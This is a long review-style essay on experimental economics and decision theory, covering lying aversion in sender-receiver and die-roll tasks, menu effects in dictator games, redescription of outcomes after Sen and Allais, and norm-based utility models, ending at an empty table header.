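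Uri Gneezy (2005) compared the sender-receiver game, where the sender had to lie to get the more profitable division, with a dictator game where people chose between the same two divisions directly. Capraro and Perc report that people were less likely to choose the more profitable division when it required a lie. If people cared only about the money, the lie should have made no difference.

Gneezy also varied how much the lie would earn the sender and cost the receiver. In *Deception*, Battigalli, Charness and Dufwenberg (2013) report that his subjects lied mainly when they stood to gain a lot or the receiver stood to lose little. They argue that guilt can explain this, and point out that the pattern is a problem both for a fixed cost of lying and for preferences over how money is distributed.

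The two games aren't quite equivalent, however, because the receiver in the sender-receiver game can ignore the message. Matthias Sutter (2009) repeated Gneezy's experiment and asked senders what they expected the receiver to do. A significant fraction told the truth because they expected the receiver to do the opposite of what the message suggested. These senders were trying to deceive, so the number of true messages overstates how many people were honest.

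The same problem affects experiments on white lies that benefit both sides. Erat and Gneezy (2012) told senders that a die had landed on 2. Both players would get $20 if the receiver guessed the number correctly and $30 if the receiver guessed wrongly. The receiver did not know these payoffs. A sender who expected to be believed could earn $10 more for each player by lying. Someone who cares only about their own money would lie, and so would an altruist or someone who dislikes inequality. Yet 35% of the 102 senders told the truth, and many researchers took this as evidence of a pure aversion to lying.

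In *Who never tells a lie?*, Vanberg repeated the experiment with 106 students in Heidelberg and found almost the same rate of truth-telling, 30%. He also asked the senders what they expected the receiver to do. Of the 32 who told the truth, 24 expected the receiver to pick a different number, and 19 of those 24 said they had chosen their message to get the highest payoff. Depending on how he treated the unclear cases, between 6% and 16% of senders behaved as if they disliked lying for its own sake. He did not pay senders for accurate answers to the questionnaire, but the most likely false answer would come from a selfish sender claiming to be honest, which would make the estimate too high.

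Vanberg then made it easier for senders to expect to be believed. In his main new experiment, 36 students played in fixed pairs, and both players in a pair knew they would always earn the same amount. Sometimes a correct guess paid them 12 euros each and a wrong one 6, and sometimes the reverse. In the 72 cases where a wrong guess paid more, the sender always lied, and in 67 of them the sender expected the receiver to follow the message. In a second experiment with 40 students, receivers could say in advance whether they would follow the message, and senders always chose the message that would give both players more.

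This is strong evidence against the idea that a third of people refuse to tell a lie that helps everyone, but weaker evidence that nobody refuses. The instructions called each pair a "team", so participants may have seen sending a false number to a teammate with the same interests as more like a move in a game than a lie.

Another solution is to give the receiver no decision. Biziou-van-Pol, Haenen and colleagues (2015), in *Does telling white lies signal pro-social preferences?*, assigned online participants to group 1 or group 2 and asked them to report which one they were in. In one version, a true report paid the participant and a passive partner 10 cents each, while a false one paid them 15 cents each. Of the 598 participants, 17% told the truth. The partner's beliefs could not affect the payoffs, so Vanberg's objection does not apply to these truth-tellers.

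Some of the 17% may have been careless. If people who clicked at random told the truth half the time, about a third of the sample would have had to click at random to account for the whole figure. That seems too many, since the experimenters excluded everyone who failed a comprehension question. But carelessness could explain part of the figure, and part of the finding that the truth-tellers gave more in a dictator game and cooperated more in a prisoner's dilemma. Biziou-van-Pol and colleagues read that finding as a sign that some people do what they think is right whatever it pays. When lying cost the participant a cent and gave the partner 20 cents more, only 23% lied, and the liars were more generous and cooperative. In each version, the people who made the rarer choice gave and cooperated more. Careless participants would produce the same pattern, because random clicking makes every rare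 choice more common, including gifts and cooperation.

The evidence on these lies is mixed. In *Are People Willing to Tell Pareto White Lies?*, Cartwright, Xue and Brown (2020) review 13 studies, of which ten found a significant aversion to telling them and three did not. The three include Vanberg's study and one by Biziou-van-Pol and colleagues in which 17% told the truth, so the answer depends partly on what counts as significant. In their own coin-tossing experiment in Britain and China, Cartwright and colleagues found that many subjects inflated their reports slightly but not enough to earn the most, even when another person would also benefit. Such partial lies are hard to attribute to confusion, because a person who tells one has evidently understood that lying earns more money.

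In the die-under-cup task, someone who rolled a 2 and someone who rolled a 5 can choose from the same six reports, with the same payments. If utility depends only on money, the roll should not affect what they report. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi (2013) estimated that 39% of their subjects told the truth. One way to estimate this share is from the worst-paid face, which nobody has a financial reason to report falsely. Honest people roll it one time in six, so if 6.5% of subjects report it, about 39% are honest. Many of the others reported a number better than average but not the best, perhaps because they did not want to look like liars.

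Reviews of many experiments, by Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2019) and by Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig (2019), confirm that people lie less than they would if they cared only about money. Vanberg suggests that subjects in these tasks may see the experimenter as the victim of the lie. This could explain why they are more honest than the senders in his own experiments, but it does not justify a utility function over money. A person who wanted the experimenter to keep the money would report the worst-paid number whatever they had rolled. Concern for the experimenter's budget could produce a roughly even spread of reports only if it happened to vary across people in just the right proportions.

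### The option to take money

John List (2007) tested menu dependence in the dictator game. The dictator started with $10 and the recipient with $5, and the dictator could give away up to $5. About 70% of dictators gave something, and a common gift was $2.50, which left each player with $7.50. List then gave another group of dictators the added option of taking $1 from the recipient. In this group, gifts no longer peaked at $2.50 and the most common choice was to give nothing, although only 20% took the dollar.

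If preferences over money are fixed, the new option can change a dictator's choice only if the dictator takes the dollar. Everyone else should do what they would have done without it. If 70% would have given something, and 20% now take, at least 50% should still be giving. Capraro and colleagues conclude that some people who preferred giving to keeping when they could not take reversed that preference when they could.

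Fehr and Schmidt's function predicts these choices especially badly. A dictator with β above one half should give $2.50 in both versions, because an equal division is still available. A dictator with β below one half should keep everything in the first version and take the dollar in the second. When taking was possible, the most common choice was to neither give nor take, which is optimal only for a dictator with β of exactly one half.

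List also ran a version in which dictators could take up to $5, with similar results, and Bardsley (2008) and Cappelen and colleagues (2013) found much the same. A likely explanation is that keeping everything looks mean when the alternative is giving but restrained when the alternative is taking. Krupka and Weber (2013) found that people's ratings of social appropriateness shift in this direction.

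### The option to leave

Dana, Cain and Dawes (2006) let dictators avoid the game and found that some would pay $1 to do so. A dictator with $10 to divide who pays to leave ends up with $9, and the recipient gets nothing. By staying, the dictator could have kept all $10, or kept $9 and given the recipient $1. A selfish person would prefer to keep all $10, and an altruist would prefer either option to leaving. Inequality aversion does not explain leaving either, because in Fehr and Schmidt's function leaving has a utility of 9 − 9β and keeping all $10 has a utility of 10 − 10β, which is higher for every β below 1.

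After the dictator leaves, the other person still exists and still gets nothing, so the dictator can still compare their payoffs even though that person is no longer a recipient. For a dollar, the dictator avoids being asked to share, and perhaps avoids giving the other person a reason to think badly of them.

Lazear, Malmendier and Weber (2012) let dictators leave the game with the full amount they could have kept by playing. Leaving divides the money the same way as playing and keeping everything, with the whole sum going to the dictator and nothing to the recipient. A dictator who shares when required to play must prefer sharing to that division, and so should stay and share if only the money matters. Many such dictators do stay, but some leave.

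Their design sorts people into three types:

| Type | If forced to play | If free to leave with the full sum |
|---|---|---|
| Non-sharers | Keep everything | Leave or stay, but share nothing |
| Reluctant sharers | Share | Leave |
| Willing sharers | Share | Stay and share |

Let V be the utility of playing the game and making one's preferred gift, and let W be the utility of leaving with the money. Willing and reluctant sharers both prefer giving to keeping everything once they are in the game, but V is greater than W for a willing sharer and less than W for a reluctant one. For a reluctant sharer, W is therefore also greater than the utility of staying in the game and keeping everything. The money is the same either way, but being asked to share and refusing leaves them worse off than never being asked.

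An experimenter who makes everyone play counts willing and reluctant sharers together, so the average gift of 28.3% in Engel's meta-analysis probably overstates how much people would give if they could easily avoid the request. Reluctance to play doesn't show that sharers are selfish, because a selfish dictator who had to play would keep the money.

### Changing only the words

Some experiments change only the wording, whereas the experiments on taking and leaving changed what people could do. The best-known example is a prisoner's dilemma presented to some players as the "Wall Street game" and to others as the "Community game". Ross and Ward reported in 1996 that the name affected cooperation. Capraro (2025), in *Human behaviour through a LENS*, cites a later study by Liberman, Samuels and Ross (2004), in which players cooperated more under the community name.

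This result is weaker evidence against utility functions defined over money than it appears, because the game's name may change what players expect of each other. Suppose mutual cooperation pays each player $3 and mutual defection pays each $1, while a lone defector gets $4 and a lone cooperator gets nothing. Suppose also that one player has Fehr and Schmidt's preferences, with α = 0.5 and β = 0.4. If the other player cooperates, this player's utility is 3 from cooperating and 4 − 0.4 × 4 = 2.4 from defecting. If the other player defects, it is −0.5 × 4 = −2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting. This player therefore cooperates only if they think the probability that the other will cooperate is above five-sixths. A friendlier name could raise their estimate above five-sixths without changing their preferences over money.

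The game's name affects behaviour without affecting the payoffs, so a theory of choice has to include it somewhere, but it might belong in the players' beliefs rather than their utility. Other labels might also affect behaviour by changing beliefs rather than utility. Mieth, Buchner and Bell (2021) found that players cooperate at different rates when the two actions are labelled "I cooperate" and "I cheat" instead of A and B. In a trust game, Burnham, McCabe and Smith (2000) had investors read about either a "partner" or an "opponent".

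Responders in an ultimatum game who know their offer have no such uncertainty. Eriksson and colleagues (2017) gave responders the usual choice but described refusal to some as "rejecting the proposer's offer" and to others as "reducing the proposer's payoff". The consequences were identical, but responders refused low offers more often when the experimenters called it rejecting. The researchers traced the difference to what people thought was morally right. "Reducing" someone's payoff draws attention to the harm done to them, while "rejecting" an offer sounds like something anyone is entitled to do.

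Dictator games provide a cleaner test because the dictator does not need to guess what anyone else will do. Capraro and Vanzo (2019) ran six versions of a dictator game with different instructions. In one, the generous action was called "boosting" the recipient. The wording substantially changed how people behaved, and Capraro and colleagues report that changes in what dictators considered morally right could explain the effect. Capraro and Rand (2018) found similar effects of wording in the trade-off game, where the chooser also decides alone.

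Changing how a choice is described does not always change what people do, but it did in two studies of the dictator game. In a "take" version of the game, the recipient starts with some or all of the money, and the dictator can take it. Krupka and Weber (2013) gave one group of dictators $10 and started another with $5 for each player. Both groups could choose the same final divisions, but dictators were more generous in the second. Swope and colleagues (2008) also found more generosity when the choice involved taking.

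Several other teams did not find that people choose differently when giving than when taking if the possible divisions of money are the same. Capraro and colleagues list Dreber and colleagues (2013), Halvorsen (2015), Hauge and colleagues (2016), and Eckel and Grossman (1996). Because the results are so divided, this comparison is poor evidence against utility functions defined over money. If there is an effect at all, it is probably small or depends on details of the experiment.

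These failures concern a different question from List's, so they are not failures to replicate his result. List gave dictators a new option that left the recipient with less than before, whereas the disputed experiments changed only who held the money at the start. They also do not undermine the findings of Eriksson and colleagues or of Capraro and Vanzo, who changed the wording of the action itself. The failures do suggest that a new description affects choices only when it changes how people judge the action, and that experimenters should check whether it does.

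### Groups, guesses and small sums

Most of these experiments compare groups, so they can show that some people's choices depend on something besides money, but not who those people are or exactly how many there are. This is enough to refute the claim that everyone maximizes a fixed function of money, but not to estimate a utility function for each person. A dictator who pays to leave can be identified individually, because that single choice is inconsistent with any plausible function of money. The same person could have had more money, or left the recipient with more, at no extra cost. Much the same is true of someone who tells the truth when a lie would certainly pay both people more, unless they were careless.

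Subjects may also try to do what they think the experimenter wants. Cartwright and colleagues raise this possibility for the experiment by Biziou-van-Pol and colleagues, in which the participant picks between two payoffs without really interacting with anyone. If subjects lied because the task seemed to call for it, 17% could be too low a figure for honesty. In List's experiment, an unusual option to take money might suggest that the experimenter expects people to be less generous. Comparing groups gives some protection, because a responder who sees only one set of possible offers, or only the word "reducing", cannot know which comparison the experimenter plans to make. In the die-under-cup task, the experimenter also cannot identify individual liars.

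A subject who gives up money for the experimenter's approval values something other than money, so a wish to please the experimenter would not rescue the money-only claim. It would, however, weaken the moral interpretation. If people keep more money when they could have taken some, and do so because they have guessed the purpose of the study, we learn about behaviour in laboratories but little about their sense of right and wrong.

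The sums were also small. Telling the truth cost Biziou-van-Pol and colleagues' participants 5 cents, and in Vanberg's repetition of the white-lie experiment, 10 euros were at stake but only one participant in 20 was paid. A utility function over money has to rank small sums as well as large ones, so violations at low stakes still count against it. But violations could become rare at high stakes if people are honest or generous mainly when it costs them little. The evidence on lying is mixed. In sender-receiver games, people lie more when they have more to gain, but in tasks with no second player, most researchers have found that higher payments do not increase lying.

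## Does putting moral facts into the outcome make utility theory empty?

In the dictator game, some people share $10 when they have to play, but take the full $10 and leave when they can. A utility function over money can't represent both choices, because it gives keeping $10 the same utility inside the game and outside it. The simplest repair is to describe outcomes more finely, so that "keeping $10" and "keeping $10 after refusing to share" can have different utilities. Savage's theory allows this, since a consequence can be anything that happens to a person. But if economists may split an outcome whenever a choice looks inconsistent, it is hard to see what choice could count against the theory.

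### A polite guest

*Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?* (Baccelli and Mongin, 2021) examines in detail an example about cake that the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen gave in 1993. A guest takes the medium slice when offered a small, a medium and a large one, but takes the small slice when offered only the small and the medium. Removing the large slice reverses the guest's ranking of the other two, so no ranking of the slices by size alone can produce both choices.

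The guest thinks it rude to take the largest slice on the plate, so we can describe each slice by its size and whether it is the largest available. Suppose the slices are worth 1, 2 and 3 to the guest, and taking the largest available slice lowers utility by 1.5.

| Slices on the plate | Utility of small | Utility of medium | Utility of large |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Small and medium | 1 | 0.5 | – |
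| Medium and large | – | 2 | 1.5 |
| Small and large | 1 | – | 1.5 |

The guest takes the slice with the highest number in each row, so one fixed function now produces both of the original choices.

Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu (2009) give a general version of this repair in *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality*. They pair each option with the menus on which choosing it counts as the same act, judged by the features that matter to the person. For the guest, taking the medium slice is one act when the plate holds a larger slice and a different act when it doesn't. They prove that this redescription can make inconsistent choices consistent but never makes consistent choices inconsistent.

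A menu can also change a choice by giving the chooser information. In another of Sen's examples, a woman accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but declines when the acquaintance offers her either tea or cocaine. Her standards have not changed, but she has learned something about her host. Either explanation could apply to List's dictator game, where the option to take money may have changed how selfish keeping everything looked, or what dictators thought the experimenter expected. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by telling dictators that a coin toss had decided whether they could take money.

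### When every choice fits

Suppose an economist includes the whole menu in the description of each option. "The medium slice from a plate of three" and "the medium slice from a plate of two" are then different options, whatever the guest cares about, and every option appears on exactly one menu. Consistency conditions compare choices from menus that share options. Since no two menus now do, violating the conditions is logically impossible, as Bhattacharyya and colleagues point out. A function that assigns 1 to whatever the person chose and 0 to everything else will fit the choices of any guest, whether polite, greedy or picking at random.

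Decision theorists have noticed this danger before. Howard Raiffa complained in 1968 that after such a repair "no longer is zero the same as zero", and Amos Tversky warned in 1975 that without constraints the theory "becomes empty from both descriptive and normative standpoints" (both quoted by Baccelli and Mongin).

Utility theory is empty if the description of each outcome includes everything, but a description can include more than money and still leave a lot out. When choosing from three slices, the guest preferred a medium slice that wasn't the largest to a large slice that was. If only size and being the largest matter, a new plate with just the medium and large slices offers the same two options, so a consistent guest must take the medium one. If each option's description included the whole menu, an economist could not use the first choice to predict the second.

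A finer description can also fail to explain the choice that prompted it. Baccelli and Mongin show this with a puzzle that Maurice Allais published in 1953. Allais thought it reasonable to take 100 million francs for certain over a gamble with a 10% chance of 500 million, an 89% chance of 100 million and a 1% chance of nothing. He also thought it reasonable to take a 10% chance of 500 million over an 11% chance of 100 million. Nobody who maximizes expected utility over money can do both. A common repair relabels the 1% outcome as "nothing, with regret". But someone who took the certain 100 million would also feel regret whenever the gamble would have paid 500 million. The repair seemed to work only because nobody had written out the regret formula. When Baccelli and Mongin include all the regrets, and let a single draw settle both options, the regrets are the same in the two decisions, so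 the minimax regret rule can't recommend the safe option in one and the risky option in the other.

### Which differences may count

In the early 1990s, the philosopher John Broome proposed limiting redescription by counting two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Taking the largest slice is ruder than taking a medium one, which is a reason to prefer the medium one. The colour of the plate gives no such reason, so the theory can again rule out some patterns of choice as inconsistent, such as taking the medium slice from a blue plate and the small one from an otherwise identical white plate.

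Broome's principle depends on a judgement about what is rational, which Baccelli and Mongin find ambiguous. It may require only that the choice fits the person's own goals, or it may require that the goals are defensible, in which case we would have to decide whether politeness was appropriate at that table. The stricter reading excludes too much for predicting behaviour, because some people may care about the colour of the plate, and a model of their choices should include it even if they have no good reason to care.

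Another philosopher, James Dreier, objected that the principle can also excuse choices that are simply inconsistent. Politeness could justify the guest's choices, but this guest may not have been thinking about manners. Dreier would separate two outcomes only if the person actually prefers one to the other, which he suggests finding out by asking. Baccelli and Mongin think this is the best of the principles, and would fall back on Broome's when nobody can find out what the person thinks. They add that asking works well for the cake example but badly for Allais's gambles, where people may not understand the theorist's distinctions.

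Baccelli and Mongin also object that redescribing the guest's options achieves very little logically. The two original choices no longer violate the consistency condition, but only because it no longer applies to them. They would prefer a theory that implies the guest's choices to one that merely permits them. This criticism is fair against anyone who redescribes only the two original plates. It is weaker against a description that also covers new plates, since the condition does apply to the plate with the medium and large slices. In response to their paper, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz favours keeping the expected-utility rule and putting the constraints on the utility function.

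### Knowing what a person cares about

Sen (1993) used the cake differently, to argue in *Internal Consistency of Choice* that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's objectives, values or norms. An observer who thinks the guest cares only about cake will see an inconsistency that disappears once the observer learns about the guest's manners.

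Bhattacharyya and colleagues argue that successful redescriptions support Sen, even though they restore consistency, because an economist has to know about the norm before choosing the right description. They also explain that an apparent violation refutes the combination of two hypotheses, that the description captures what the person cares about and that the person chooses consistently. They conclude that an observer can never be certain that someone is inconsistent, because the description may always have missed something.

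Most other scientific theories could also be defended forever in this way, because researchers test them together with other assumptions and can blame those assumptions when a prediction fails. The usual solution is to find separate evidence for the assumptions. Here, that means learning what the person cares about from something other than the disputed choice.

Dietrich and List (2017), in *What Matters and How it Matters*, record such information by representing a moral theory as the properties that matter in each context and a ranking of which sets of properties outweigh which others. In their version of the cake example, politeness permits any slice except the largest. The only property needed is whether a slice is the largest on offer, and a slice that isn't always beats one that is. As Schwarz notes in discussing their work, politeness isn't an intrinsic property of a biscuit, so the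 relevant properties have to include relations between an option and its context. But Dietrich and List warn against writing the entire context into the option, because each option could then occur in only one context, and it would make no sense to ask whether an act permissible in one context would also be permissible in another.

Theories can include the same property but differ in the weight they give it. Walter Bossert and Kotaro Suzumura model a norm as removing the forbidden options before the person chooses. Bhattacharyya and colleagues object that people sometimes break norms when they want something enough. Someone who loves mangoes and hasn't had one for five years may take the last mango in the bowl, but would leave the last pear. The two views predict different choices from the plate with only a small and a large slice. A guest who never takes the largest slice takes the small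 one, while the guest in the table, who only dislikes taking the largest, takes the large one.

Observing more choices will not always settle the matter, however. Dietrich and List stress that two moral theories can agree about which acts are right but disagree about why. One guest may leave the large slice because taking it is rude, and another because someone else might want it. If they would make the same choice from every plate, only evidence other than their choices can distinguish their motives. Experimenters therefore try to measure the moral variable separately, for example by asking other people how appropriate each action is.

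### One utility or several

In *Rational Fools* (1977), Sen distinguished two ways of caring about other people, sympathy and commitment. *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) quotes his example of torture. Someone who feels ill on learning that others are being tortured, and tries to stop it, acts from sympathy. Someone who feels no worse for knowing about it, but thinks it is wrong and is prepared to act, is motivated by commitment.

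Commitment separates what people choose from what is good for them. If someone gives away $50 out of commitment, a utility function representing their choices must rank giving the money above keeping it, but a function measuring their welfare may do the opposite. In a passage reproduced in *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006), Sen wrote that someone "must be a bit of a fool" to have no use for the distinctions between their interests, their welfare, what they think they should do and what they actually do. He complained that economists expect one preference ordering to represent all four.

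John Harsanyi drew one such distinction in the 1950s, between the personal preferences a person actually has and the ethical preferences they would have if they judged impartially. Eggleston (2017), in *Decision Theory*, describes an impartial chooser as one who doesn't know who they will be and assumes an equal chance of being anyone. If a selfish dictator has $10 to divide and each player's utility is the square root of their money, the dictator's personal preference is to keep everything. For an impartial chooser, keeping everything means an equal chance of a utility of 3.16 or 0, which averages 1.58. An equal split gives 2.24 for certain, so the dictator's ethical preference is to share. Harsanyi used this idea to defend utilitarianism, the view that we should maximize total well-being. The two sets of preferences don't by themselves determine what the dictator will do.

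Sen proposed adding rankings of rankings, or metarankings. A dictator who keeps the $10 might still think it better to be someone who prefers sharing. An economist who looked only at the dictator's choices would miss this. But a metaranking doesn't predict a choice either, unless we also know how closely people follow it.

Etzioni (1986), in *The Case for a Multiple-Utility Conception*, argued that people pursue at least two kinds of utility, pleasure and morality, and that neither reduces to the other. He wanted to separate the sense of having met an obligation from every other satisfaction. He also argued against the worry that theorists would keep adding utilities until the confusion drove them back to a single one.

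Isaac (1997), in *Morality, Maximization, and Economic Behavior*, replied that a theory with two utilities still has to predict what people do when the two conflict. If people settle these conflicts consistently, a single function can represent the result. Etzioni himself wrote that people balance moral commitments against pleasures and are less likely to keep a commitment when keeping it requires a large sacrifice, which is the kind of trade-off a single utility function describes. The two motives remain distinct even when they appear in the same function. A person's wish to help a stranger is still about the stranger when it is included in that person's utility function.

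Isaac admits that people might not settle these conflicts consistently, because someone can have a clear moral theory and a clear view of their own interests but no principle for choosing between them. Nearly all the students in Andreoni and Miller's experiment made consistent choices when trading their own money against someone else's. This is good evidence that a single utility function can describe choices about small gifts, but weaker evidence that one can describe choices about promises or lies. Absolute prohibitions raise separate problems.

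For predicting choices, then, Isaac's argument is stronger than Etzioni's. But Sen's objection still holds, because once the utility function includes commitment, higher utility no longer means that the person is better off.

### Following a rule

Many moral motives take the form of rules. People who follow rules can still be maximizing something, though some critics of economics think otherwise. Nida-Rümelin (2005) shows why in the collection *Entscheidungstheorie und Ethik*. Suppose a person can choose between three acts, whose certain results they rank as good, fair and poor. The act with the good result is a theft, and the person believes stealing is wrong. They prefer the act with the fair result to the theft, even though they prefer the theft's result. If they rank the theft below both other acts, their ranking of acts is complete and has no cycles, so a utility function can represent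 it.

This function has to range over acts as well as their results, which conflicts with Savage's framework, where an act is identified with its outcomes. We could keep that framework by making "having stolen" part of the outcome. Nida-Rümelin instead keeps acts and results separate, so that he can accept maximization while denying that people should always bring about the best results.

Nolan (2021), in *What Would Lewis Do?*, considers the same combination in the work of the philosopher David Lewis and finds it consistent but strange. Someone who thinks it wrong to steal from friends must give the theft a lower utility, even if it would let them do more good through a charity. The utility they maximize is therefore not the amount of good in the world. This is odd only if we expect utility to measure moral value rather than merely represent choices.

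Isaac adds that some people follow rules without considering the circumstances, such as shoppers who keep to rigid budget categories. These shoppers don't weigh their options each time, but if their habits are stable, their choices may still pass every test of consistency. So passing these tests doesn't show whether someone values a moral rule or just follows it out of habit.

### A taste for tipping

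A model with moral outcomes is testable only if economists state which moral facts distinguish the outcomes before looking at the choices the model is supposed to explain. They must be able to observe those facts, or a reasonable proxy for them, without relying on those choices. They must also apply the same facts to other situations, where the model's predictions could be wrong.

Isaac discusses an explanation that fails this test. People leave tips in restaurants they will never visit again, and an economist could explain this by saying they have a "taste for tipping". The outcome "saved $5 by not tipping" then has a lower utility than "tipped $5". But the only evidence for the taste is the tipping, and it predicts only more tipping. If people stopped, the economist could say they had lost the taste.

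Isaac prefers to suppose that people care about fair exchange, because this one motive explains many kinds of behaviour. Researchers can also test it against other evidence. Before looking at the tip, they can ask other customers how good the service was, and the model predicts smaller tips for worse service. It also predicts that people who tip strangers will tend to return more money as trustees in a one-shot trust game. If they returned no more than anyone else, that would count against the explanation. This could easily happen, because Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues found that generosity, punishment and inequity aversion were only weakly related across people.

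## Adding a norm to the utility of money

To avoid explaining gifts by a mere "taste for giving", economists have to measure what people think is right separately from what they choose. The most common approach gives each available action a norm score, which represents how right or appropriate the action is, and adds this score to the value of the money:

u_i(a) = v_i(π_i(a)) + γ_i · N(a)

Here π_i(a) is the money person i gets from action a, and v_i is the value i places on that money. The norm score N(a) is positive for actions people approve of and negative for actions they disapprove of. The weight γ_i is i's norm sensitivity, or how much i cares about following the norm relative to getting money. Someone with a norm sensitivity of zero cares only about their own money.

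The score applies to the action rather than the final division of the money. Two actions can therefore have different scores even if they pay everyone the same, and an action's score can change when the other options change.

### How a new option changes who shares

Suppose a dictator has $10, gets 1 unit of utility from each dollar kept, and can either keep everything or give away $5. Suppose also that keeping everything has a norm score of −0.8 and an equal split has a score of +0.8 (both scores are invented). If γ is the weight on the norm score, keeping everything has a utility of 10 − 0.8γ and an equal split has a utility of 5 + 0.8γ, so the dictator splits the money if γ is above 5/1.6, or 3.125.

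Now suppose the dictator may also take a dollar of the recipient's own money. Keeping the $10 looks less selfish beside this new option, so its score rises to −0.2, while the score for sharing stays the same. The dictator now prefers sharing to keeping only if γ is above 5. A dictator with a γ of 4 shares in the first situation, where sharing has a utility of 8.2 and keeping has a utility of 6.8. In the second situation, the utility of keeping rises to 9.2, so the same dictator keeps the money.

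If taking the dollar has a score of −1, its utility is 11 − γ, which is higher than the utility of keeping only if γ is below 1.25. Everyone with a γ between 1.25 and 5 neither takes nor shares. List found this same pattern, and the model produces it by changing only the scores, without changing anyone's norm sensitivity.

### Where the norm score comes from

Economists agree more about the form of this function than about what the norm score should measure. In an early general version from 2007, Levitt and List added a moral cost or benefit to the value of the money. They thought it would depend mainly on how much an action harms others, on society's rules, and on how closely someone is watching. They also assumed that the more money an action brings the chooser, the more it harms others. This is true in the dictator game, but Capraro and colleagues point out that it fails when a responder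 rejects a low offer, which leaves both players with less. They consider this a minor flaw, because the moral cost could depend directly on other people's money instead. The formula also doesn't specify how to measure the moral cost, which is a more practical problem for experimenters.

In *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, Krupka and Weber made the second term measurable by using injunctive norms, meaning what people believe others approve or disapprove of. Their function N(a) scores each action from −1 to 1 according to a shared judgement of how appropriate it is, so it can distinguish a slightly stingy gift from a very stingy one.

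Another approach is to calculate the scores. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov (2021), in *A Theory of Injunctive Norms*, start from how dissatisfied each player would be with an outcome when others would have been better for them. The outcome with the least total dissatisfaction gets the highest score. As a simple illustration, we can measure a player's dissatisfaction with an outcome by adding up how many more dollars the player would have received in each better one. The table does this for a reduced version of List's experiment, in which the dictator starts with $10 and the recipient with $5.

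| Dictator's action | Final money (dictator, recipient) | Total dissatisfaction without the take option | Total dissatisfaction with the take option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | $10, $5 | 7.5 | 8.5 |
| Give $2.50 | $7.50, $7.50 | 5 | 8.5 |
| Give $5 | $5, $10 | 7.5 | 13.5 |
| Take $1 | $11, $4 | – | 10.5 |

Giving $2.50 causes the least dissatisfaction when there is no take option, but adding that option makes keeping everything just as good. As in the invented example, keeping looks better when taking is possible, but here the scores are calculated rather than guessed or surveyed. This makes the theory easier to prove wrong than one that needs new ratings for every game.

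Capraro and Perc replace the shared score with P_i(a), which is how morally right person i thinks action a is. This is i's personal norm, so two people in the same game can have different scores as well as different sensitivities. Bašić and Verrina add both a social-norm score and a personal-norm score to the value of the money, each with its own weight, so a person can care about one norm and ignore the other.

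A few other models have a related structure. Akerlof and Kranton (2000) made utility depend on a person's identity, which includes norms for how people in their social categories should behave. López-Pérez (2008) assumed that a norm specifies the right action at each point in a game, and that people who violate it feel an emotion such as guilt or shame. In Kessler and Leider's (2012) model, utility falls as a person's action moves further from the one the norm prescribes.

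Kimbrough and Vostroknutov (2015), in *Norms Make Preferences Social*, build on Kessler and Leider's version. If there are 2 units of money to divide and the norm is to split them equally, a dictator who keeps x has a utility of

x − φ · g(|x − 1|)

where φ is the dictator's norm sensitivity and g is a cost that rises ever faster with distance from the equal split. If g is the square of the distance and φ is 1, for example, the dictator keeps 1.5 and gives 0.5. A more sensitive dictator gives more, though never more than half. If the norm instead allows dictators to keep everything, perhaps because they earned the money, sensitive and insensitive dictators both keep it all. In this model, caring about norms makes people generous only where the norm is generous.

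### Paying people to match each other

People asked how appropriate an action is may report their own opinion, say what sounds good, or answer carelessly. Krupka and Weber wanted them to report the shared judgement instead, so they turned the survey into a coordination game, in which players earn money by matching each other's answers.

Krupka and Weber recruited 199 people in Pittsburgh and Michigan, who read about a dictator game without playing it. For each possible action, they chose one of four ratings, from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate". Krupka and Weber then picked one action at random and paid $5 or $10 to everyone whose rating of it matched the most common one in their session. They left out a neutral rating because people might have chosen it just to match each other. They converted the four ratings to −1, −1/3, 1/3 and 1, and averaged them.

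About half of the raters read about a standard game, in which the dictator starts with $10. The others read about a "bully" version, in which each player starts with $5 and the dictator can give or take up to $5. The same eleven final divisions are possible in both. In the standard game, keeping everything had an average score of −0.80 and an equal split had an average of 0.87. A final division of $8 for the dictator and $2 for the recipient scored −0.44 when the dictator gave $2, but −0.67 when the dictator took $3. The raters agreed less about gifts of more than half, which some considered inappropriate.

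Raters might coordinate on what they think most people do rather than on a norm. Krupka and Weber reply that the raters would then have to believe that nearly everyone splits the money equally, which is far from what dictators do. Two later studies support the method. Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton (2015), in *Identifying social norms using coordination games*, found similar ratings from dictators, recipients and people with no stake in the game, so self-interest doesn't seem to distort the ratings much. Krupka, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *When in Rome*, applied the method to tipping and punctuality, where norms are known to vary between countries. Krupka and Weber report that in earlier work on the same two norms, foreign-born students gave different ratings when matching Americans than when matching people from their home country. This suggests that people report the norm of the group they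 are trying to match.

Experimenters can't pay for accurate reports of personal norms in this way, because nobody else knows the right answer. Capraro and Perc suggest asking people how morally right they think each action is. Someone who intends to keep the money may say that keeping it is fine, in which case the choice may explain the rating rather than the reverse. Asking a separate group avoids this problem, but then the experimenter learns only the average personal norm, not the differences between individuals that P_i(a) was meant to capture.

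### What the ratings predicted

Once the scores are known, a regression can estimate how much weight people give to them and to money. Krupka and Weber used a model in which the probability of choosing an action is proportional to

e^(βπ(a) + γN(a))

Here β is the weight on each dollar and γ is the weight on the norm score. People usually choose actions with high utility but sometimes choose others. The estimates describe a group rather than any one person.

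The ratings led to two predictions about the bully game. Every action that leaves the dictator with more than half got a lower rating than in the standard game, so more dictators should split the money equally. But the rating fell least for taking everything, so dictators who don't split equally should be more likely to take it all.

Krupka and Weber tested this with 106 new dictators. Leaving aside the nine who gave more than half, 17% split the money equally in the standard game and 37% in the bully game. Among those who left the recipient with less than half, 40% (16 of 40) left nothing in the standard game and 52% (16 of 31) in the bully game. The first result is fairly strong. The second was statistically significant in a regression that controlled for class size, but the difference is small and could easily arise by chance.

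The table compares the dictators' choices with those implied by Krupka and Weber's ratings and estimated weights (0.656 for a dollar and 1.858 for the norm score).

| Recipient ends up with | Standard: model | Standard: actual | Bully: model | Bully: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
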